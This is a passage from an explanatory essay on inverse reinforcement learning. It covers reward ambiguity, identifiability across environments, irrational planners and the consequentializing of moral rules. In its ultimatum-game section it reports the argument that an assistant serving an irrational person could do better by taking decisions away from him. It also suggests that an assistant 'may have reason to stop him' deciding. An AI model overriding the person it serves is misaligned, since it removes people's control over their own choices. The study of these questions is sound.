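which gives about 9.49. The agent moves with probability e^(9 − 9.49), or about 0.61.

The table gives this true reward and three others that differ from it only by potential shaping.

| Reward function | Moving | Staying | Each step in B | Chance of moving, door open | Chance of moving, door locked | Chance of moving, door open, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
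| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability reward | −0.49 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Enjoys moving | 2.94 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Dislikes moving | −2.94 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

These rewards predict the same behaviour while the door is open, so no amount of observation under that condition could tell them apart. Their predictions differ once the door is locked, when an agent that tries to move pushes at the door and ends up back in A. Under the true reward, the agent gains nothing by pushing and does so 50 per cent of the time. The log-probability reward includes the value of reaching B in the reward for pushing, so it still predicts that the agent will push 61 per cent of the time. An agent that enjoys moving would push 95 per cent of the time.

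For every probability strictly between 0 and 1, some reward fits the open-door record perfectly and predicts that probability for the locked door. This is because the locked-door prediction has log-odds of 0.9 × (Φ(B) − Φ(A)), where Φ is the potential that turns the true reward into the alternative, and the open-door record does not restrict that difference.

The rewards also imply different things about how well off the agent is. Under the true reward, B is worth 10 and A is worth 9.49, so the agent is better off once it has moved. For the agent that enjoys moving, A is still worth 9.49 but B is worth only 6.73, because the largest reward came from going through the door. The log-probability reward makes both worth 0. So even a perfect record of someone's choices, with the planner known, shows only how much better one plan is than another from the same starting point, not whether the person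 is better off where they end up.

The prediction for a locked door depends on whether the extra reward is for pushing or for arriving in B. In the table, the bonus of 2.94 is for the push, even if it doesn't lead to B. If the bonus is for arriving in B, locking the door removes it and the prediction goes back to 0.50. The two versions give identical behaviour while the door is open, because pushing then always leads to B. Ng, Harada and Russell let the reward depend on the next state as well, as in the second version, and proved that shaping of that kind preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

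Skalse and Abate identify a separate kind of ambiguity, which arises because a softmax policy depends only on the expected reward of each action. An observer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing the behaviour, as long as the expected reward stays the same, and can assign any reward to an outcome that never happens. No one at the open door has ever seen the agent push and fail, so the record doesn't determine the agent's reward for that outcome. They show that this second ambiguity rules out any guarantee about new transition probabilities, while potential shaping rules out any guarantee about new discount factors.

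They also prove that a small change in the environment is no safer than a large one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the transition probabilities change at all, even in one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

To see why, suppose the door jams once in a hundred pushes instead of being locked. The true reward still predicts that the agent moves with probability 0.61. A reward of 900 for moving, 0 for staying and −99 for each step in B also fits the agent's behaviour at the open door, but it predicts 0.84 for the door that jams. An agent with this reward pushes to get the 900 and is penalised for being in B, so an occasional chance to push again is worth a lot to it. A larger reward for moving, offset by a larger penalty in B, would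 have an even larger effect.

This worst case depends on enormous rewards. An observer who ruled those out could keep the predictions close whenever the environments were close, but the limit on reward size would be an assumption about the agent rather than something learned from its behaviour.

### If the agent never makes a mistake

The softmax observer can write down everything the open door reveals in a single equation. For the rewards of moving, staying and spending a step in B, it is

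r(move) + 9 r(B) − 10 r(stay) = 9.

The first two terms are the discounted total from moving immediately, and 10 r(stay) is the discounted total from staying forever. All four rewards in the table satisfy the equation, apart from rounding.

If the agent is perfectly optimal, it always moves, and the observer learns only that the left side is greater than zero. The reward in B could be 1,000 per step or 0.001. The three rewards could lie anywhere in half of the space, whereas a softmax agent's behaviour would confine them to a plane.

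In Skalse and Abate's description of the general case, the observer can choose any new long-run value for each state. The rewards of the optimal actions must then add up to exactly those values, but the reward of every other action can be as low as the observer likes. With a softmax agent, if the noise has the assumed shape, the observer can tell how much worse each suboptimal action is from how rarely the agent takes it.

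This extra freedom matters in practice. Suppose A also had a window leading to a third place. An agent that always used the door would never reveal whether it would rather climb out of the window or stay where it was. Skalse and Abate prove that, in all but the smallest environments, an optimal policy doesn't determine how the agent ranks the other policies. An observer can learn from it only which policies are best, and only if the agent takes every action that ties for best.

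### Predictions that come out the same

For some questions it doesn't matter which of the equivalent rewards the observer picks. Suppose we subtract a toll of 1 from the agent's reward when it moves through the open door. All four rewards in the table then predict that it moves with probability 0.57. They agree because subtracting the same toll from two rewards that differ by potential shaping leaves that difference unchanged, so the two still imply the same policy.

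But the toll must be known in units of reward. An observer who knows only that the toll is £1 also needs to know how much a pound matters to this agent, and the open door gives no information about that.

The true reward and the log-probability reward also predict the same behaviour if we add any known bonus or penalty, double the whole reward, or remove an action without changing where the remaining actions lead. Their predictions differ if we double only the reward in B. The true reward then predicts a 0.84 chance of moving, while the log-probability reward, which is 0 in B, predicts no change.

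In 2021 the economist Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues published general conditions for telling which counterfactual predictions the data determine. Their approach is sensible for anyone who needs a forecast rather than a theory of someone's values. A government may not need to identify the reward to predict what a subsidy will do. It generally does need to identify the reward if it plans to change what people's actions lead to, or if it wants to know who will be better off afterwards.

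### Trying to separate reward from value in one environment

Machine learning researchers have tried to remove the ambiguity without observing behaviour in other environments. In 2017 Justin Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from those of a machine that imitates the expert. They built the classifier's score from a reward part and a shaping part, hoping the reward part would still apply in other environments. Kang finds that when training succeeds perfectly and the transitions are deterministic, the score equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, so the method recovers only the log-probability reward.

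Getting from there to the true reward takes further conditions, the most important being that the reward depends only on the state. At the door, this would mean that moving and staying have the same reward, and the equation then correctly gives B a reward 1 higher per step than A. If the agent actually enjoys moving, the restriction gives the same answer and fits the behaviour just as perfectly, but the answer is wrong. The restriction helps only if there is independent reason to think the agent cares about where it is and not about what it does.

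### Watching the agent somewhere else

A second environment can supply the missing information. If the agent pushes at the locked door half the time, moving and staying must have equal rewards. Combined with the open-door equation, this means the reward for B must be exactly 1 higher than either. The only thing left undetermined is a constant added to all the rewards, which no behaviour could reveal.

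Changing the discount factor also distinguishes between the rewards. A less patient agent with the same reward and γ = 0.5 moves through the open door with probability 0.55, which is inconsistent with the other three rewards in the table. Impatience reduces the weight of the reward in B but not the reward for the push, so comparing a patient agent with an impatient one separates the two.

Cao and colleagues prove in general that if two softmax agents share a reward function and their situations differ enough, an observer who knows both policies can determine the reward up to a constant. The situations differ enough if no non-constant potential changes the rewards in the first situation in a way that some potential in the second could match exactly. This condition usually holds when the actions have varied effects on where the agent goes next.

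In practice, the differences between the environments also have to be large. Suppose the observer knows the open-door policy exactly but misestimates how often the agent pushes in the second environment by one percentage point. The estimated reward for moving is then off by about 0.04 if the second environment has the locked door, but by about 27 if it has the door that jams once in a hundred pushes, although the theorem applies equally to both.

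The two agents must also have the same reward, and the observer must know their discount factors. The observer can't infer a discount factor from one policy, because the identification theorem supplies fitting rewards for any γ. An observer who saw the first agent's 0.61 but believed that γ was 0.5, and that both actions in A had a reward of 0, would conclude that B had a reward of 1.41 per step, which would fit the policy perfectly. If patient and impatient people also want different things, comparing them is much less informative.

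A deadline removes the need for a second agent. When one step is left and nothing follows it, B's future reward is irrelevant, so the odds of moving directly reflect how much the agent likes or dislikes the move itself. Under the true reward, the chance of moving is 0.50 with one step left, 0.57 with two and 0.60 with three. Cao and colleagues extend a result by Kim and colleagues to show that a record of behaviour under a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward does not change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth to the agent, and the agent has enough different routes through the states.

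Experimenters can change the environment themselves, as when a psychologist rebuilds a maze between a mouse's runs. Amin and Singh study this case for perfectly optimal agents whose rewards depend only on the state, and separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity they can't. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in zero point and scale. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, since it makes all behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can remove all other ambiguity, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

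A series of lotteries shows how a few choices can be enough to estimate a state's reward. Suppose the best state has a reward of 1, the worst has a reward of 0, and the agent stays permanently in whichever state it reaches. The agent first chooses between reaching an intermediate state for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If it chooses the intermediate state, that state's reward is at least a half, and the next lottery can offer a three-quarters chance of the best. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards, so ten choices locate the reward to within about a thousandth.

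Few experimenters have this much control, particularly when their subjects are people. Amin and Singh therefore also consider a fixed menu of environments, and show that always choosing the one expected to be most informative comes close to the best possible plan. Cao and colleagues typically need only two well-chosen environments because they study a softmax agent, whose behaviour reveals more than that of an optimal agent, which shows only whether an action is optimal.

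### A determined reward may still be untested

The agent's behaviour at the locked door rules out three of the four rewards in the table, but it doesn't test the claim that the agent is a softmax agent with some fixed reward for each state and action. If the agent had pushed at the locked door 20 per cent of the time, the observer would have concluded that it dislikes pushing, by 1.39 units, and raised the estimated reward in B to match. Any two rates strictly between 0 and 1 determine exactly one reward, up to the constant. Inferring the reward therefore uses both observations and leaves none to test the model.

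The impatient agent could then provide a test. Rates of 0.61 at the open door and 0.50 at the locked one rule out every reward except the true one. If the impatient agent has that same reward and a discount factor of 0.5, the model predicts a rate of 0.55. The observer has nothing left to adjust, so a different rate would count against the model. The deadline provides a similar test. The rates with one step and two steps left fix the reward, whatever they are, and the rate with three steps left can then contradict it.

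Cao and colleagues allow for this in their theorem, which says that the reward consistent with both agents' behaviour is either determined up to a constant or does not exist. If it doesn't exist, at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong. Suppose the impatient agent moved 40 per cent of the time instead of 55. No fixed reward would fit all three rates, but that alone wouldn't show which assumption was wrong. The two agents might want different things, the observer might have the wrong discount factor, or the agents might not choose by softmax.

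## What changes when the observed agent may be irrational?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the planner, the procedure by which the agent turns its reward into behaviour, and has to infer only the reward. But people plan badly, lose their tempers and misread instructions, and nobody can write down exactly how. If the observer has to infer the planner too, the ambiguity is much worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping. Even a perfect record of what someone would do in every environment no longer shows whether they want the things they pursue.

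### Any reward fits with some planner

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p contains all of the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π in full, to set aside the difficulties of learning from limited data.

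Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for any reward. An unconstrained planner can therefore fit any behaviour, just as an unconstrained reward term can, so the observed policy rules out no reward function.

A planner that ignores the reward and always produces π is compatible with π even if the reward is zero everywhere. A rational planner is compatible if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The most troublesome pair reverses the signs of both the true planner p and the true reward R. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, then −p(R) = p(−R), and so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. When p with R describes someone who skilfully gets what he wants, −p with −R explains the same behaviour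 as that of someone who just as skilfully gets what he hates.

### Four readings of a rejected offer

The responder in the ultimatum game accepts an offer of x units with log-odds of 2x − 5. At least four pairs produce exactly these acceptance rates.

On the fairness reading, each unit of money adds 1 to his reward, and accepting subtracts 1 for each unit the offer is below an even split. He chooses by softmax with σ = 1. An offer of 1 is worth 1 − 4 = −3 to him, so he usually turns it down.

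Alternatively, he may care only about money, still worth 1 per unit, but get angry at low offers. Each unit of shortfall then lowers his log-odds of accepting by 1 without changing what he wants, and if he refuses, he later wishes he had taken the money. The 4 that was a fairness penalty in the reward is now a bias in the planner.

The third possibility is that he misunderstands the rules. He cares only about money, with a reward of 2 per unit, and chooses by softmax, but he wrongly believes that after a rejection a coin toss decides whether he gets 5 units or nothing. He therefore expects an average reward of 5 from rejecting (2.5 units) and a reward of 2x from accepting x units.

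Finally, his planner may be perverse, so that worse actions are likelier, and his reward for accepting may be 5 − 2x.

| Reading | Reward for accepting 1 unit | Reward for accepting 5 units | Best answer to an offer of 1 | Best answer to an offer of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −3 | 5 | Reject | Accept |
| Regretted anger | 1 | 5 | Accept | Accept |
| Mistake about the rules | 2 | 10 | Accept | Accept |
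| Perverse planner | 3 | −5 | Accept | Reject |

Rejecting the offer actually earns him 0 in every row. The rows imply the same behaviour, but a software assistant that answers offers on his behalf should act differently depending on which row is true. If he values fairness, the assistant should turn down the offer of 1. If he regrets his anger, it should take the money, and it may have reason to stop him from making the decision himself. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes more generally that a machine that serves an irrational person's preferences does better, by its own estimate of those preferences, if it takes control away from him.

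Mindermann and Armstrong measure how much is lost by picking the wrong pair as regret, the long-run value of the best policy minus that of the policy the helper follows. Adapting a result by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. The proof starts from the reward R and the policy that together produce the largest regret, M. That policy is the worst for R and so the best for −R. The value of the helper's policy under R lies between the best and the worst. Its regret under R is the distance down from the best, and its regret under −R is the distance up from the worst. These distances add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more. In the ultimatum game a coin toss achieves this bound, so a helper with no assumptions about the responder's planner has no safer policy than answering at random.

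Some of the readings in the table make different predictions about new situations. If the experimenter explains the rules and the responder believes the explanation, the coin-toss reading predicts log-odds of 2x, so he should now accept 88 per cent of offers of 1. If he still accepts 5 per cent, that reading is wrong. A modeller could reply that the responder misunderstood the explanation too, and could defend the reading indefinitely by adding a new mistake after every failed prediction.

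Anger and fairness are harder to separate. Suppose the responder has to wait an hour before answering, and the modeller expects the anger to be gone by then. The log-odds should rise to x, so he should accept 73 per cent of offers of 1. If he does, the urge to reject has faded. But he may care about fairness when an insult is fresh and care less an hour later, in which case the reward itself changed. The delay shows that his calm and heated answers differ, but not which one reflects what he values.

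### More environments and simpler explanations

In the previous section, observing the agent at a locked door ruled out rewards that had fitted its behaviour perfectly at an open one. This worked because the observer knew that the agent chose by softmax. A second agent could lose 1 for each step in state B, where the original gained 1, and choose by the reverse of softmax. It would move with exactly the same probabilities as the original, whether the door is open or locked and whether the agents are patient or impatient, so it would pass every test that the original passes.

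The same holds in general, because −p(−R) equals p(R) in every environment. Amin and Singh's experiments can remove nearly all the ambiguity about an agent known to be optimal, but they cannot distinguish the original planner and reward from their reversed versions. Requiring the person to plan the same way everywhere doesn't help either, because the reversed planner is as consistent as the original.

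Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that we can't choose between compatible pairs of planner and reward by preferring the simpler one, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy also needs only a few extra lines to become the planner that ignores its reward, or the reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

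The true pair and its reverse differ by two minus signs. A preference for short programs might favour the true pair by that much, but it would favour the reverse in a programming language whose basic operation is minimising. Someone could also invent a language in which the true pair is a single character, so the theorem applies only to languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express operations such as "negate this" or "run this on that".

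Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay for goods. A planner that describes the bias has to specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains the resulting behaviour but not the judgement about how much of it is error. If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might avoid the degenerate pairs, but it would still not reliably distinguish R from −R.

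Other definitions of simplicity fail in similar ways. Counting running time as well as program length does not remove the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not remove them either, because a modeller can pair a planner that ignores the reward in half of the states with a reward function that, in the other half, rewards whatever the agent did.

Simplicity still helps predict behaviour, since a rule as short as the straight line 2x − 5 gives good reason to expect the next offer to follow it too. But all four readings in the table contain the same line, so its simplicity supports them equally.

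### When the assumed planner is wrong

Most researchers get around the theorem by assuming a planner, usually some version of noisy rationality. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because they partly define what counts as a mistake and no observation could establish them. Nobody can infer values without such assumptions, so the need for them is no objection to inferring values. But an observer needs to know how much damage a wrong assumption does.

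Steinhardt and Evans give several examples in which the inferred values are badly wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes he knew it was closed will conclude that he wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords appears to enjoy resetting them. If a pilot hits back by reflex when a passenger attacks him, software that records the blow as an ordinary action will treat it as evidence of his values. The responder's flash of anger raises the same problem.

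In another simulation, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational agent would do the work at once or never. After she has waited six days, a model that assumes she acts optimally apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her caring less about the result than about avoiding the work. When she then does the work, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, and it never assigns a high probability to that conclusion.

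Predicting actions more accurately may not correct errors in the inferred reward. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys the work predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that has the right goal but is slightly mistaken about how she plans may well do worse, in which case a method that scores models by their predictions would choose the wrong reward.

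In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how wrong the observer's assumed planner can be. When the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a close variant of softmax, the inferred reward has the right best policies if and only if the real planner gives the best actions the highest probability in every state. Their proof assumes that the agent takes every action at least occasionally. The responder with regretted anger breaks this condition because he usually rejects offers of 1 and 2, although accepting would be better for him, so the observer concludes that he ought to reject them.

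Milder anger would satisfy the condition. If each unit of shortfall took only 0.2 off the log-odds, he would accept 55 per cent of offers of 1 and a larger share of every higher offer. The observer would correctly infer that accepting is always best. But the inferred rewards for the five offers would be 0.2, 1.4, 2.6, 3.8 and 5 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An assistant using the inferred rewards to choose between accepting only offers of 5 and accepting only offers of 1, 2 and 3 would choose the first, but the responder would be better off with the second. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer using the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the model's sole error is a wrong value for the amount of noise. With the model of perfect optimality, any error can make the ranking wrong.

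If the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward will give even the right best policies. The responder who believes in the coin toss is an example, since he plans with imagined transition probabilities and the observer uses the real ones. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct values for these parameters do not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. An arbitrarily small error in either can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one on the previous section's 0-to-1 scale of distance between rewards, and they describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated.

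A small error in the policy can have an even larger effect, with distances approaching 1. Two people who accept an offer 50.1 and 49.9 per cent of the time behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so a tiny error in the planner or the data can reverse the inferred preference. However, this distance ignores how strong preferences are, and reversing a very weak one may do little harm. These are also worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards could exclude some of them, provided the true reward remains among the candidates.

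A bias can even be informative if the observer models it correctly. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with an agent near a hole. A rational agent steers away from the hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which one is larger.

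### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

An observer can get a better planner by watching people in tasks where it already knows what they want. With R fixed, their behaviour is evidence about p alone, and the observer can then use p to infer rewards elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated agents in small grid mazes. Some of the agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. The researchers trained a neural network planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more.

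They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. In one version the network first learned to imitate an optimal agent, which builds in the assumption that people are close to rational. In another it had no such training. The table gives the reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal agent's actions in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

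| Method | Reward earned, average over all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, no starting assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

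The last row illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. The method with no assumption about rationality predicted actions best, even in mazes it had not seen, but its inferred rewards were almost worthless. It earned the same 2.6 per cent for every kind of agent, as one would expect if its learned planner did not use the reward. So a value model can pass a test on held-out situations and still be wrong about what the agent values.

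On average, learning the planner worked better than using either assumed planner, but the neural network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact calculation that assumed the agent was near-optimal, they inferred better rewards for all six kinds of agent that acted without random noise, including the biased ones. When they added noise to the optimal agent, the calculation scored only 8.7 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards.

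Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the same maze benchmark, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of agent. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it at a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. A machine trained on the inferred rewards covered about 82 per cent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

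Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data their method does as well as the behaviour allows. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because the method trains on behaviour paired with its true reward, and new behaviour must come from the same source as the training data. In the experiments the demonstrators were programs and the rewards came from the simulator. They leave open how to train the method when someone first has to estimate the rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the preferences of someone who is still learning the task, whereas the earlier studies of suboptimal behaviour it reviews treat the person's policy as fixed.

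With people, the difficulty is finding tasks whose rewards we know. We might watch the responder choose between sums of money with no proposer involved, on the assumption that he wants the larger sum. If he nearly always takes it, we conclude that he plans well, and we attribute his rejections in the ultimatum game to a fairness term. But if only low offers make him angry, his anger doesn't appear in the first task, and we mistake it for a value. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Treating the rewards as known is also an assumption about values. If someone labelled every task with the negative of its true reward, the method would learn the perverse planner, infer reversed rewards everywhere and fit the behaviour just as well.

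### Asking the person, or looking inside

Asking the responder can help us tell regretted anger from a sense of fairness, but only if we assume something about how his words relate to what he wants. His answer is also behaviour. A complete policy includes what he would say to every question, so the theorem covers speech too. In some compatible pair, he values fairness and claims regret to seem practical.

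*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes such an assumption explicit. The robot first watches unguided demonstrations, then asks the person to attend to particular features and watches again. The model uses one reward for both sets of demonstrations but assigns different levels of rationality, high for the features the person was told to attend to and low for the rest. The researchers set those levels themselves, on the reasonable view that people do better at what they have just been asked to think about.

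We can test the responder's regret if we make a similar assumption, that what he says and chooses when calm reflects his reward. If he says he regrets rejecting low offers, he should then be willing to instruct the assistant in advance to accept them. If he refuses, either his regret was not sincere or the assumption is wrong. If he agrees, we have better evidence that he rejects low offers in anger and later regrets it, although someone who considers his angry rejections a better guide to his reward could still call the instruction a mistake.

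Mindermann and Armstrong doubt that a person's own assessment can settle the matter, because it changes with circumstances. They cite work by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The order of questions can also change what people say about their values. This is a good reason not to rely on a single interview, but a weaker objection to a judgement that someone repeats over several weeks after hearing both sides. Trusting that judgement over one made in anger is still a normative assumption.

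Observers could also look at how the person reaches a decision. The appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes a poker game in which Alice holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, observers could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

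But the code settles the question only if its variables are named accurately, and the signals in a brain aren't labelled. A scanner might find a signal that rises with every stingy offer and makes the responder more likely to reject it. We would still have to decide whether that signal is part of what he wants or something that interferes with it.

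## Can every moral principle be written as a term in the reward?

If the responder rejects low offers on principle, a modeller may want to write that principle into the responder's reward function. Moral philosophers do something similar, called consequentializing. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many moral theories seem to conflict with it because they forbid acts such as lying even when they would do more good. To consequentialize such a theory, a philosopher looks for a way to rank outcomes so that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes.

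Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes a recipe that James Dreier published in 1993, which builds whatever features of an act a theory treats as relevant into the consequences. If breaking promises is wrong, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. The outcome of an act then has to include the act itself as well as its effects. Douglas Portmore explained the motivation in 2007. As Schroeder summarises him in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, people find it compelling that one may always bring about the best outcome, but they dislike what utilitarianism implies about particular cases, and a better ranking of outcomes might let them keep the idea without those implications.

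In a single environment, a moral principle can always be written as a reward, because some reward function fits any policy. But a moral theory covers every choice that anyone could face, and it is harder to find one ranking that gives the right answer in all of them.

### A rule against lying

Suppose Anna has a rule against lying. Five of her colleagues are each about to lie to a customer about a late delivery, and one false message from Anna would make their lies unnecessary. A modeller who writes her rule as a penalty on lies has to decide whose lies to penalise.

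| A penalty of 1 applies to | Anna could lie once to prevent five lies by colleagues | Anna could lie once now to prevent five later lies of her own |
|---|---|---|
| All lies | Lying costs 1, refusing costs 5: she lies | Lying costs 1, refusing costs 5: she lies |
| Anna's lies | Lying costs 1, refusing costs 0: she refuses | Lying costs 1, refusing costs 5: she lies |
| Anna's lies at the present moment | Lying costs 1, refusing costs 0: she refuses | Lying costs 1, refusing costs 0: she refuses |

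On an ordinary day Anna's lies neither cause nor prevent other lies, so all three penalties imply the same behaviour. An observer who has watched her only on ordinary days can't tell whether she wants less lying in the world or wants not to be a liar.

The last column needs some explanation, since Anna could apparently just tell the truth later. Suppose she knows that she gives in under pressure, and that unless she lies today she will tell five lies next week. Many people would say that the rule still forbids today's lie. The reward function gives that answer only if the penalty applies just to the present moment, so Anna on Monday and Anna on Tuesday must have different reward functions. Ordinary discounting is no substitute. If the five lies would come one per step from the next step on, and γ is 0.9, their total discounted penalty is about 3.7 times the penalty for one lie today, so she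 lies now. She would refuse only if γ were below about 0.51, which would make her just as impatient about everything else.

Counting one lie by Anna for more than five by other people may seem odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the usual defence, using a man who could break one promise to stop two other people from breaking theirs. Breaking it might be better overall, but he is specially responsible for his own promises, so he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. Schroeder replies that a non-consequentialist may reasonably find it hard to believe that my lie now is many times worse than your lie, or than my own lie next week, even if the lies are otherwise alike.

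### Theories that no single ranking fits

Brown proves that a moral theory fits one complete ranking of outcomes, the same for everyone and for every choice, exactly when it meets three conditions. When people face the same options, the same ones must be right for all of them. There must always be at least one right option. If one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one must not be right in any other choice where both are available.

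Anna's rule breaks the condition about people. Compare an outcome in which Anna lies and her colleague Ben doesn't with one in which Ben lies and Anna doesn't. If Anna has to choose, the rule requires the outcome in which Ben lies, but if Ben has to choose, it requires the one in which Anna lies. No ranking they share can put each outcome above the other.

The obvious repair is to give each person a separate ranking. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Many combined rankings would fit the separate ones equally well, because nobody's choices depend on how an outcome for Anna compares with an outcome for Ben. Howard disputes that the repair is needed, claiming in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a theory can give outcomes the same value for everyone and still contain rules like Anna's. The dispute matters less for inverse reinforcement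 learning, since a reward function describes only one agent.

The condition that some option is always right excludes moral dilemmas. Suppose Anna has promised a friend to keep his illness secret, and his employer asks her about it directly. She can lie, confirm it, or stay silent, which would also give the secret away. If lying and breaking promises are always wrong, all three options are wrong. But any ranking of a finite set of options has at least one at the top, and consequentialism permits whatever is at the top. A reward function could make all three options very bad, which would give Anna a reason to avoid such situations, but it could not make the best of them wrong.

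Martin Peterson accounts for dilemmas with a cyclic ranking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lying ranks above confirming, confirming above silence, and silence above lying, so each option is worse than some alternative and none is permitted. A reward function can't represent this ranking, because it gives each option a number and numbers can't be ordered in a cycle. Dreier instead rejects theories with dilemmas as implausible, and claims only that every *plausible* theory has a consequentialist equivalent. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, so the reply is reasonable here. But it needs independent grounds, because if philosophers call a theory implausible whenever it has no consequentialist equivalent, their claim can't fail.

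Theories that require only a good enough result violate the remaining condition. Brown's example permits any act that produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would. If three acts would produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the threshold is 96 and the 80-unit act is wrong. If a 60-unit act replaces the 120-unit act, the threshold falls to 80 and the 80-unit act becomes right, although the 100-unit act is still available. A ranking would have to place the 80-unit act below the 100-unit act in the first choice and level with it in the second.

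### Penalties that nothing can outweigh

Dreier's recipe leaves open how much each bad consequence counts. For an absolute rule against lying, he gives the lie a lexically prior penalty, meaning that other considerations matter only when options tie on lying. Schroeder describes the penalty as infinite. A reward function normally contains only finite numbers, and whether a finite penalty is enough depends on whether Anna faces risk.

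Suppose that Anna's other rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that γ is 0.9. Those rewards can't add up to more than 10, so a penalty of 11 for lying is enough to keep her from ever choosing an act that is certain to involve a lie when she could be truthful instead. A penalty of 1,000 would produce the same behaviour. But if she is offered a job that is worth 1 to her in total and carries some chance that she will lie to a client, the two penalties lead to different choices. With a penalty of 11, she takes the job if the chance is below about 9 per cent. With a penalty of 1,000, the limit is 0.1 per cent. The size of the penalty therefore matters a lot when people don't know what their acts will lead to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory so that he can apply it to such cases.

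If Anna's rule is absolute even under risk, she refuses the job however small the chance that she will have to lie. No finite penalty for lying gives that result. Her preferences violate continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that Bowling and colleagues use. She prefers the job without a lie to no job, and no job to a lie, so continuity requires some gamble between the job and the lie to be exactly as good to her as no job. No such gamble exists, because she would rather have no job than take any chance of lying.

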